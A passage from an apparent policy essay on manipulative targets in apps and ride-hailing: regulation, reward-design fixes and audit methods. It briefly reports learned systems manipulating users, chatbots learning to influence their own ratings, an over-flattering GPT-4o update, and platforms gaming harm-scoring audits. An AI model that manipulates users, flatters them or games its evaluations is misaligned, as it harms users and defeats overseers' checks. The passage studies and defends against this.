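These rules would stop hidden or shifting targets, but not badly chosen ones. The app could openly offer a fixed target of 17 lessons, report progress accurately and let anyone refuse. Users who accepted would still be much worse off than with a target of 10. Disclosure also does little for people who don't think through what they are told, and most of the warehouse workers didn't think through the ratchet. For these cases, regulators need to either limit targets directly, as Britain's cap on bonuses does, or change what the system is rewarded for.

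### Honest goals

One objection to such rules is that goals help people. Someone who wants to exercise, save money or learn Italian may be grateful for a target that makes her feel bad about stopping. Zhou and colleagues' learned step goals kept people walking more than a fixed goal did, and streak messages got more Peruvian pupils to practise maths. A general law against exploiting loss aversion would ban many of these tools.

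The three rules mostly avoid this problem because they don't restrict honest targets, but the distance rule could block some useful help. One simulated patient in Nofshin and colleagues' study needed support only at the last step before her goal, so the best software for her had to respond to her distance from it. The rule should therefore cover odds, offers and difficulty but not encouragement, and people should be able to opt in to a coach that adjusts difficulty for them.

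The fixed-target rule creates a similar problem when a goal turns out to be too hard. An exception that lets the company lower the goal can also keep people going against their interest. A driver who has done 93 rides and decided to go home might stay out if the app suddenly cut her target from 96 to 94. A better exception would let the target change only when the person asks.

### Changing what the system is rewarded for

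A designer can try to remove a system's incentive to take particular actions instead of forbidding them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes doing this for "delicate" parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and their reference point could be another.

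An action can raise reward along several causal paths. A new target might lead a user to do more lessons because it helps her plan her week, or because it changes what she counts as a loss. The proposal is to give the system credit only for paths that do not pass through the delicate part. In symbols, the system chooses the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have been in if the system had taken some default action ā instead.

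Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push him into a river. An ordinary learner pushes him in. A robot with the new objective evaluates each action as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

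In the language app, the objective would score every target as if the user's reference point were still zero. Her predicted effort would be 10 for any target, so the app would have no incentive to choose or avoid 17 and could still pick it by chance.

That is a general weakness of the method. It removes the incentive to influence the delicate part, but the system may still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. The interests still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the site chose articles at random.

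The practical drawbacks are considerable. Designers need a causal model of how the system affects people, and they have to observe something about people's states of mind. Experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral question. The system gives up reward by design: the robot earns 1 instead of 10, and a company whose revenue depends on lessons completed may not want to make that trade.

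Another approach is to penalize the influence itself, whether or not it was an accident. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before a recommender goes live, how it would change what users like. The designers define a set of safe shifts and can then subtract a penalty from the recommender's reward if the predicted shifts stray too far from that set. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those without it.

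This approach addresses side effects, which path-specific objectives do not. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designers have to assume a model of how preferences lead to choices. The penalty can also discourage welcome changes, such as developing a taste for Italian films. The main difficulty with targets is that they may not change a person's preferences at all. A user can do 17 lessons this week to avoid a loss and like Italian as much as before, so the penalty would need to track her reference point as well.

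A simpler option is to reward the system only for immediate results. This removes the incentive to make people lose a game now so that they come back later. But the reward then leaves out later harm too, which is why Twitter's notification system counted later responses. Short horizons also don't help with biases that act immediately, such as when a near miss leads someone to raise their next bet. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop that keeps the best-performing versions of a system can bring the long-term incentive back.

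The remaining option is to reward what people endorse on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models users who act partly on impulse. Some content makes people take the next item without deciding whether they want it. A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot distinguish this content from content they value, so raising engagement can make them worse off.

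An app could instead ask users a week later whether they were glad they had kept going, and use the answers as its reward. Of the four changes, only this one could distinguish a useful goal from a harmful one. If users valued their Italian enough, the app might learn to set a target of 15 for people who were glad to be pushed and no target for the rest.

But users' answers are slow to arrive, scarce and often careless, while the app records every lesson automatically. People who quit in annoyance are the least likely to reply. Worse, a system rewarded for good answers may learn to influence them, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did with ratings. Asking later and having someone else ask would help, but probably wouldn't solve the problem completely.

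### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

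The Act covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if that was not their objective. This matters for learned targets, because a company could otherwise say that it never intended the targets its software learned. But the harm requirement is demanding. A system that secretly kept a gambler playing until he lost his savings would be a strong candidate for the ban, while one that kept millions of people playing a puzzle game for an extra half hour each evening might not be.

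The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design does not require significant harm, but its scope is narrower. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It leaves out practices already covered by EU consumer and data-protection law, which include many misleading sales tactics. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the Act.

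The planned Digital Fairness Act is supposed to fill some of the gaps in consumer law, including those on addictive design and unfair personalization. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal imposes no duties on companies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text and that text takes effect.

In the United States, states have made most of the relevant rules. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. The provision closest to a rule on manipulative targets would have required companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. New York's law on AI companions,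 in force since November 2025, also relies on safety procedures and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person.

New York and California have also passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. The laws define these feeds mainly by whether they select posts using information about the user, so a company could switch to a chronological feed and still keep a streak or a misleading progress bar. New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes its rules.

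### What AI developers have promised

Two leading AI companies have published guidelines for their assistants' behavior that reject engagement as a goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says its models should not pursue revenue or upselling for the company as an end in itself. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do.

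The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not flatter people or actively optimize for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for instance through false urgency.

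An assistant that followed either document would not withhold part of an answer to get the user to send another message. But the commitments are voluntary, and training does not always produce the behaviour a document describes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The documents also mainly govern what the assistant says. A company could follow them in every conversation and still choose between versions of its model by how many users came back the next day.

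## Detecting manipulative targets

Rules against manipulative targets help only if someone can tell when a company breaks them. A tester's ability to do so depends on their access to the company's data and software. A gambler sees only the results of her own spins, while a union may have trip records from a few hundred drivers, and a regulator might be able to run the company's software.

### Counting near misses

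Near misses on a slot machine are the easiest case, because chance provides an exact benchmark. Suppose three independent reels each show a cherry once in 20 spins. The probability of exactly two cherries is

3 × (1/20)² × (19/20) = 0.0071

or about 0.7 percent. If a player saw two cherries on 10 of her first 100 spins, luck would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce that many less than once in 100 million tries. Someone or something must have engineered the display.

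This calculation requires the true odds for each reel, which players may not know. They can still count how often cherries appear on each reel and check whether the reels are independent. If cherries appear on each of three independent reels in 11 percent of spins, exactly two cherries should appear in 3.2 percent of spins (3 × 0.11² × 0.89). A rate of 10 percent would mean that something links the reels, such as software that picks a losing picture after the draw.

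A manufacturer can also produce near misses without linking the reels. If the first two reels each show a cherry once in 3 spins and the third only once in 889, the chance of a jackpot is about 1 in 8,000, the same as with three reels that each show a cherry once in 20 spins. But two cherries appear in 11 percent of spins. Because the reels are independent, this machine passes the second check, and a tester would have to notice how rarely the third reel shows a cherry. Nevada's old rule allowed these near misses.

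Games of skill have no such benchmark. A level that many players fail by one move may just be well matched to their ability. A tester would need a comparison group, such as players whose starting boards the game picks at random.

### Why a pile at the target proves little

When many people finish right at a target, this shows how they respond to the target, but not how the system treats them. Marathon times cluster just under four hours even though nobody moves the finish line. Many drivers could likewise finish the week exactly on a target of 96 rides without the app manipulating them.

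Manipulation could even reduce the number of drivers who finish exactly on the target. For example, if 100 drivers reach 95 rides, 90 of them might normally complete the 96th. If the app held back that last ride and 20 of those 90 went home, 70 drivers would finish on 96 and 30 on 95. A quiet Sunday evening could have the same effect, so a tester also needs to know what the system did while those drivers were waiting.

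### Comparing waits near a target and far from it

With a log of ride offers, a tester can compare how long drivers wait when they are close to a bonus and when they are far from one. Suppose the averages are 10 minutes and 8 minutes, so that offers come at a 25 percent higher rate to drivers who are far away. If waits follow the exponential distribution used earlier, the number of completed waits needed to detect this is

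N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.25)² ≈ 630

split evenly between the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If being close to a bonus cut the rate of offers by 25 percent, which would raise the average wait to 10.7 minutes, about 380 waits would be enough. A difference of 5 percent would take about 13,000.

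These are small numbers for a company that arranges millions of trips, but each driver waits for her last ride only once per bonus. To collect 315 such waits, a union would need about six drivers who got within one ride of a weekly bonus every week for a year. In practice it would need more, because the waits are not independent when a storm or a concert affects many of them at once.

The tester also has to count drivers who give up, because a log of completed trips doesn't include their waits. Suppose nine drivers get an offer after an average of 8 minutes and a tenth goes home after 48 minutes without one. If the tester leaves out the tenth driver, the average wait per offer is 8 minutes. Including that driver's time gives nine offers in 120 minutes of waiting, or one every 13.3 minutes.

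Waits also depend on place and time, and many bonuses end on the same evening. The usual solution is a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Kala (2025) uses one to test whether algorithmic pay affected drivers differently depending on how often they turned down rides. The regression includes separate effects for each location and hour, so it compares drivers working in the same area at the same time. A similar regression could estimate how the wait for an offer changes with a driver's distance to the target.

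However, a regression can adjust only for recorded variables, and it may miss that drivers close to a bonus park in different spots or turn down more long trips. In the survey in which a third of drivers said offers slowed near a bonus, 73 percent of those who had declined low fares said the app then offered them fewer rides or only more low fares, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. If they are right, a driver near a bonus might wait longer because she has declined low fares, even if the system ignores her bonus.

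Two recent projects had some of the data for a distance test but did not report one. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues worked with a drivers' union in Colorado whose members suspected that platforms deliberately kept them from qualifying for bonuses. To check, drivers would have had to take a screenshot of every offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving. The researchers and the union decided this was too much work and potentially dangerous, so they studied the platforms' share of fares instead, using more than 76,000 trips by 45 drivers.

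Binns and colleagues got their data from legal requests for drivers' personal records, which typically produced 40 to 45 files per driver. They found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. But they could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers, and they did not examine whether waiting times varied with how close a driver was to a bonus.

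### Assigning targets at random

If a company randomly gives half its drivers a target of 96 rides and the other half 106, the two groups should be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded. Regression doesn't guarantee this, because it adjusts only for recorded differences.

But the lottery alone is not quite enough, because the drivers who reach 95 rides in the two groups may not be alike. A driver with a target of 96 may push through a slow evening to reach 95, while a similar driver with a target of 106 gives up at 80. A company could avoid this by waiting until a driver with a target of 96 reaches 95, then randomly giving the dispatch system either her real target or a false one of 106. She still sees 96 on her screen and gets her bonus at 96. Since both groups of drivers see the same target, a consistent difference in their offers must come from the system.

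Outsiders can't change what the system receives, but they can test it by pairing drivers. Two drivers with similar cars and records could wait side by side, one a single ride short of a bonus and the other without a bonus. Novara Media's *Taken for a Ride* quotes Uber's head of driver operations, Neil McGonigle, as saying that a trip goes to the closest driver with the shortest arrival time. If nothing else affects who gets a trip, each driver in a pair should get the first offer about half the time.

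If being close to a bonus tripled a driver's average wait, as in the earlier example of withholding, the other driver in the pair would get the first offer three-quarters of the time. About 30 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Pairing also controls for local conditions that aren't in any log, such as a train that has just arrived.

The two drivers could still differ in their history with the company, which also determines who gets a bonus. One solution is for volunteers to randomize their own targets. Uber lets eligible drivers choose between tiers, so they could toss a coin to choose between earnings goals of, say, $500 and $700. If two drivers with different goals have each earned $490, one is $10 from a bonus and the other is $210 from one. Volunteers would also need to work the same schedule whichever goal they drew, because otherwise the goal would again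 affect who reaches $490.

Consumer Reports has made side-by-side checks of this kind for passengers. Two people looked up the same Uber route in Florida at nearly the same time, and one saw a discounted fare of $89.05 while the other saw an undiscounted fare of $65.95. For a ride in New York, 17 of 29 people got prices within two cents of each other, but others saw prices from under $40 to almost $50. We can tell from such checks that prices differ between customers, but not why, because their accounts differ in many ways and nobody assigned those differences at random.

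### Looking for drift in people's choices

A tester may have records of what users did and what rewards the system gave, but no other information about the system's decisions. George and colleagues propose looking for manipulation in the users' behaviour. They fit a very small neural network to each person's choices and examine the state the network settles into.

Like Dezfouli and colleagues' network, theirs keeps a running summary, x, of a person's past choices and rewards, but it has only four internal units, so researchers can work out what it does. The audit feeds the trained network the same event over and over, in which the person picks one option and gets no reward. Eventually the summary stops changing:

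x* = f(x*, a, r = 0)

This resting state, or fixed point, corresponds to a preference between the two options. On a log-odds scale, the preference is L = ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If p is 50 percent, L is 0.

When an adversary controlled the rewards, the resting value rose from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds (p < 0.001), equivalent to a change in probability from 44 to 75 percent. The proposed audit would compute this value for each user of an app and flag any value that drifts outside the range found among people nobody is steering.

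People's resting values before the manipulation also predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). The 36 percent who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at first. But if susceptibility was measured as the change from a person's first value, random error could account for part of the correlation. If the network's first estimate of someone's value is too low, later estimates will tend to be higher even without any manipulation.

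A regulator could use such predictions to protect vulnerable users, but a company could use them to find people who are easy to steer.

The method covers only two of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, choosing between two squares and holding back a response. Neither had a visible target or progress bar, and both lasted minutes rather than months. In daily life, people's habits also change for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as a new job or a helpful coaching app. Even if natural variation triggered a flag for only 1 percent of users, an app that manipulated no one would produce 10,000 flags among a million users. A sudden rise in the share of flagged users would be more informative than any single case.

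The amount of data is another limit. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* tested networks of this kind on eight sets of human and animal data and found that they predicted choices better than standard models. The networks needed only a few hundred choices per person when the researchers also used data from other people. A driver makes that many choices in a few weeks, but someone who does one language lesson a day would take most of a year, and by then the app may have changed several times.

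### Inspecting the system

A tester with access to the software no longer has to infer the policy from its effects. She can run the previous section's test on simulated drivers, changing only the target and checking whether the chance of an offer changes. She can repeat this thousands of times without making a real driver wait.

A policy that uses completed rides as a proxy for the distance to the bonus target would still pass. The tester can therefore also train two versions of the system from scratch, one with this distance as an input and one without. If only the first holds back rides when a driver is near a bonus, it was using the distance. If both do, the second has probably found a proxy. The tester could then remove likely proxies, such as rides completed or hours until the bonus expires, one at a time, or train a third version in a simulation where nobody gets a bonus.

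A test for manipulation needs several training runs of each version, because the same method can produce different policies. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners failed their test in 10 of 30 runs. If a third of runs produce manipulation, a tester who trains the system once has a two-thirds chance of missing it. If she trains it ten times, the chance that every run shows no manipulation is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent.

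Retraining also needs a simulation of how drivers react, and an inaccurate one can give the wrong answer. For example, a system will not learn to exploit loss aversion if the simulated drivers have none.

It may also be possible to work backwards from the policy to the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a sensible choice. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply this to language models by comparing a model before and after training on human ratings. In their approach, the reward for an action a in situation s is

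R(s, a) = ln[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] + c(s)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the policy before training, and c is a constant for each situation.

Suppose a driver is one ride short of a bonus, and the untrained policy makes her an offer within ten minutes 50 percent of the time, while the trained one does so only 20 percent of the time. Leaving out the constant, the recovered reward is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, for making an offer and ln(0.8/0.5), or +0.47, for holding back. The trained system thus acts as if holding back were worth 1.39 more than making an offer. If both policies make an offer 50 percent of the time to a driver who is 40 rides short, the difference is zero. The recovered reward therefore depends on the distance to the target, even if no such term appears in the company's code.

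In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the recovered rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher. The researchers could also break the recovered rewards down into features, such as a preference for long answers, and identify those that the model was exploiting. This step required a set of known examples of bad behaviour. The researchers did not test the method on bonuses or targets.

More than one reward can explain the same policy. A system that withholds the last ride a driver needs for a bonus might be saving the cost of the bonus or keeping the driver available. A tester can distinguish these by checking what the system does when she is about to log off. It should let her leave without the ride if it gains from unpaid bonuses, but find her one if it gains from having drivers online.

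### When a company games the audit

Once a regulator publishes a test, a company can aim to pass it without treating people any better. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this problem in recommender systems. In their setup, the regulator uses software to score each item's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and limits the average score of what the platform recommends. But the platform can often show the same harmful item with different captions or wording, and the software may give these versions very different scores.

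In one example, a harmful item scores 0.85 in its original form and 0.10 in an altered form that is just as harmful. If the limit is 0.10, a platform can show only the altered version and pass, even though all of its content is harmful.

The proposed repair gives every version of an item the highest score that any version receives. Both forms then score 0.85, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them. The paper proves that this is the mildest repair that treats all versions alike and never lowers a version's score. The table shows how much harmful content the most profitable strategy contains under each scoring rule.

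| Limit on average score | Harmful share, each version scored separately | Harmful share, highest score used for all versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The repair also provides a guarantee that holds whatever the platform wants:

harmful share ≤ average score / α

α is the highest score of the harmful item that the software detects least well. In the example, α is 0.85, so a platform that meets a limit of 0.20 can show at most 23.5 percent harmful content. If the software recognizes no version of some harmful item and α falls to 0.05, the bound is 400 percent, which is useless. Burnat and Davidson recommend leaving such items out of the guarantee and reporting them separately.

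All of the tests used invented data, and the repair depends on people agreeing about which versions are equivalent. Labelling errors weaken the guarantee. High average agreement among labellers isn't enough, because the platform could concentrate on the few mislabelled items. It could also create new kinds of version that the regulator has not listed.

The same weakness would affect an audit of driver bonuses. If a regulator limited the average wait for the last ride before a bonus, a company could offer that ride promptly and delay the four before it. A similar fix would be to score the last five rides as a group, using the longest of their five average waits. The regulator would have to allow for chance, because the longest of five measured averages is usually a little above the true average. If the true average for each ride were 8 minutes and the regulator measured 300 waits per ride,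 an honest company would typically score about 8.5 minutes.

Even then, a company could shorten the waits near an earnings goal but send the driver trips worth only $4 each. An audit of such a bonus has to measure the pay offered per hour as well as the wait. A company could also recognize the regulator's test drivers and treat only them well, which is a reason to use ordinary drivers' records too.

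### What the tests say about intent and harm

Most of these tests do not show intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A count of near misses can show that a pattern is not due to chance, but not who or what caused it. A random change of target can show that the system responds to distance. To show that it does so because holding back rides increases its reward, a tester has to change the reward, or how simulated drivers react, and see whether the trained policy changes accordingly.

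Tests of the software cannot show what the company's managers knew when they introduced it. But an audit can make their knowledge easier to prove later, because a company that has received the report can no longer say it did not know.

Harm requires separate evidence, and a randomized comparison could measure some of it. If withholding added 16 minutes to the average wait, it would cost a driver who values her time at $20 an hour more than $5. If it also caused 20% of drivers to miss a $100 bonus, the lost bonuses would average $20 per driver.

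In a game or language app, where users mostly stand to lose time, a tester would have to compare how glad people with different targets were that they continued. A gradual change in users' choices is weak evidence of harm because a good exercise coach might cause one too.

### Data that workers and regulators can obtain

In Britain and the EU, anyone can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The drivers in Binns and colleagues' audit did this with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, but getting the data often required complaints to regulators and legal representation. Fields could also change meaning without explanation. From February 2022, a field that had recorded the passenger's fare no longer seemed to do so, and it became usable again only about a year later.

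New York and Chicago require ride-hailing companies to release trip data, but Calacci and colleagues point out that the data leave out game-like features, which would include bonuses. A Colorado law that their project helped shape requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. The law makes it easier to record what drivers are offered but does not cover how the system chooses between drivers.

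The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further. According to Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them*, platforms must give workers, their representatives and the authorities detailed information about automated monitoring and decision-making. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, although the number of rides left before a bonus does not obviously count. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions and ask for a person to review significant ones.

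Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted the required laws. They wrote that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

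For feeds, games and chatbots, the Digital Services Act is more useful. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. This covers about 25 services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a conference talk that called the access helpful but imperfect. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026).

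These companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as long and hard to understand, and presents a searchable library of them. A risk assessment may show that a company tests its reward system, but it can't replace logs.

Access to platform data can also take a long time. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to open its data to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

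To test for receding bonuses, a union would need to ask for records of every offer made to each driver, including those she declined, along with all her waiting time and her target at each moment.
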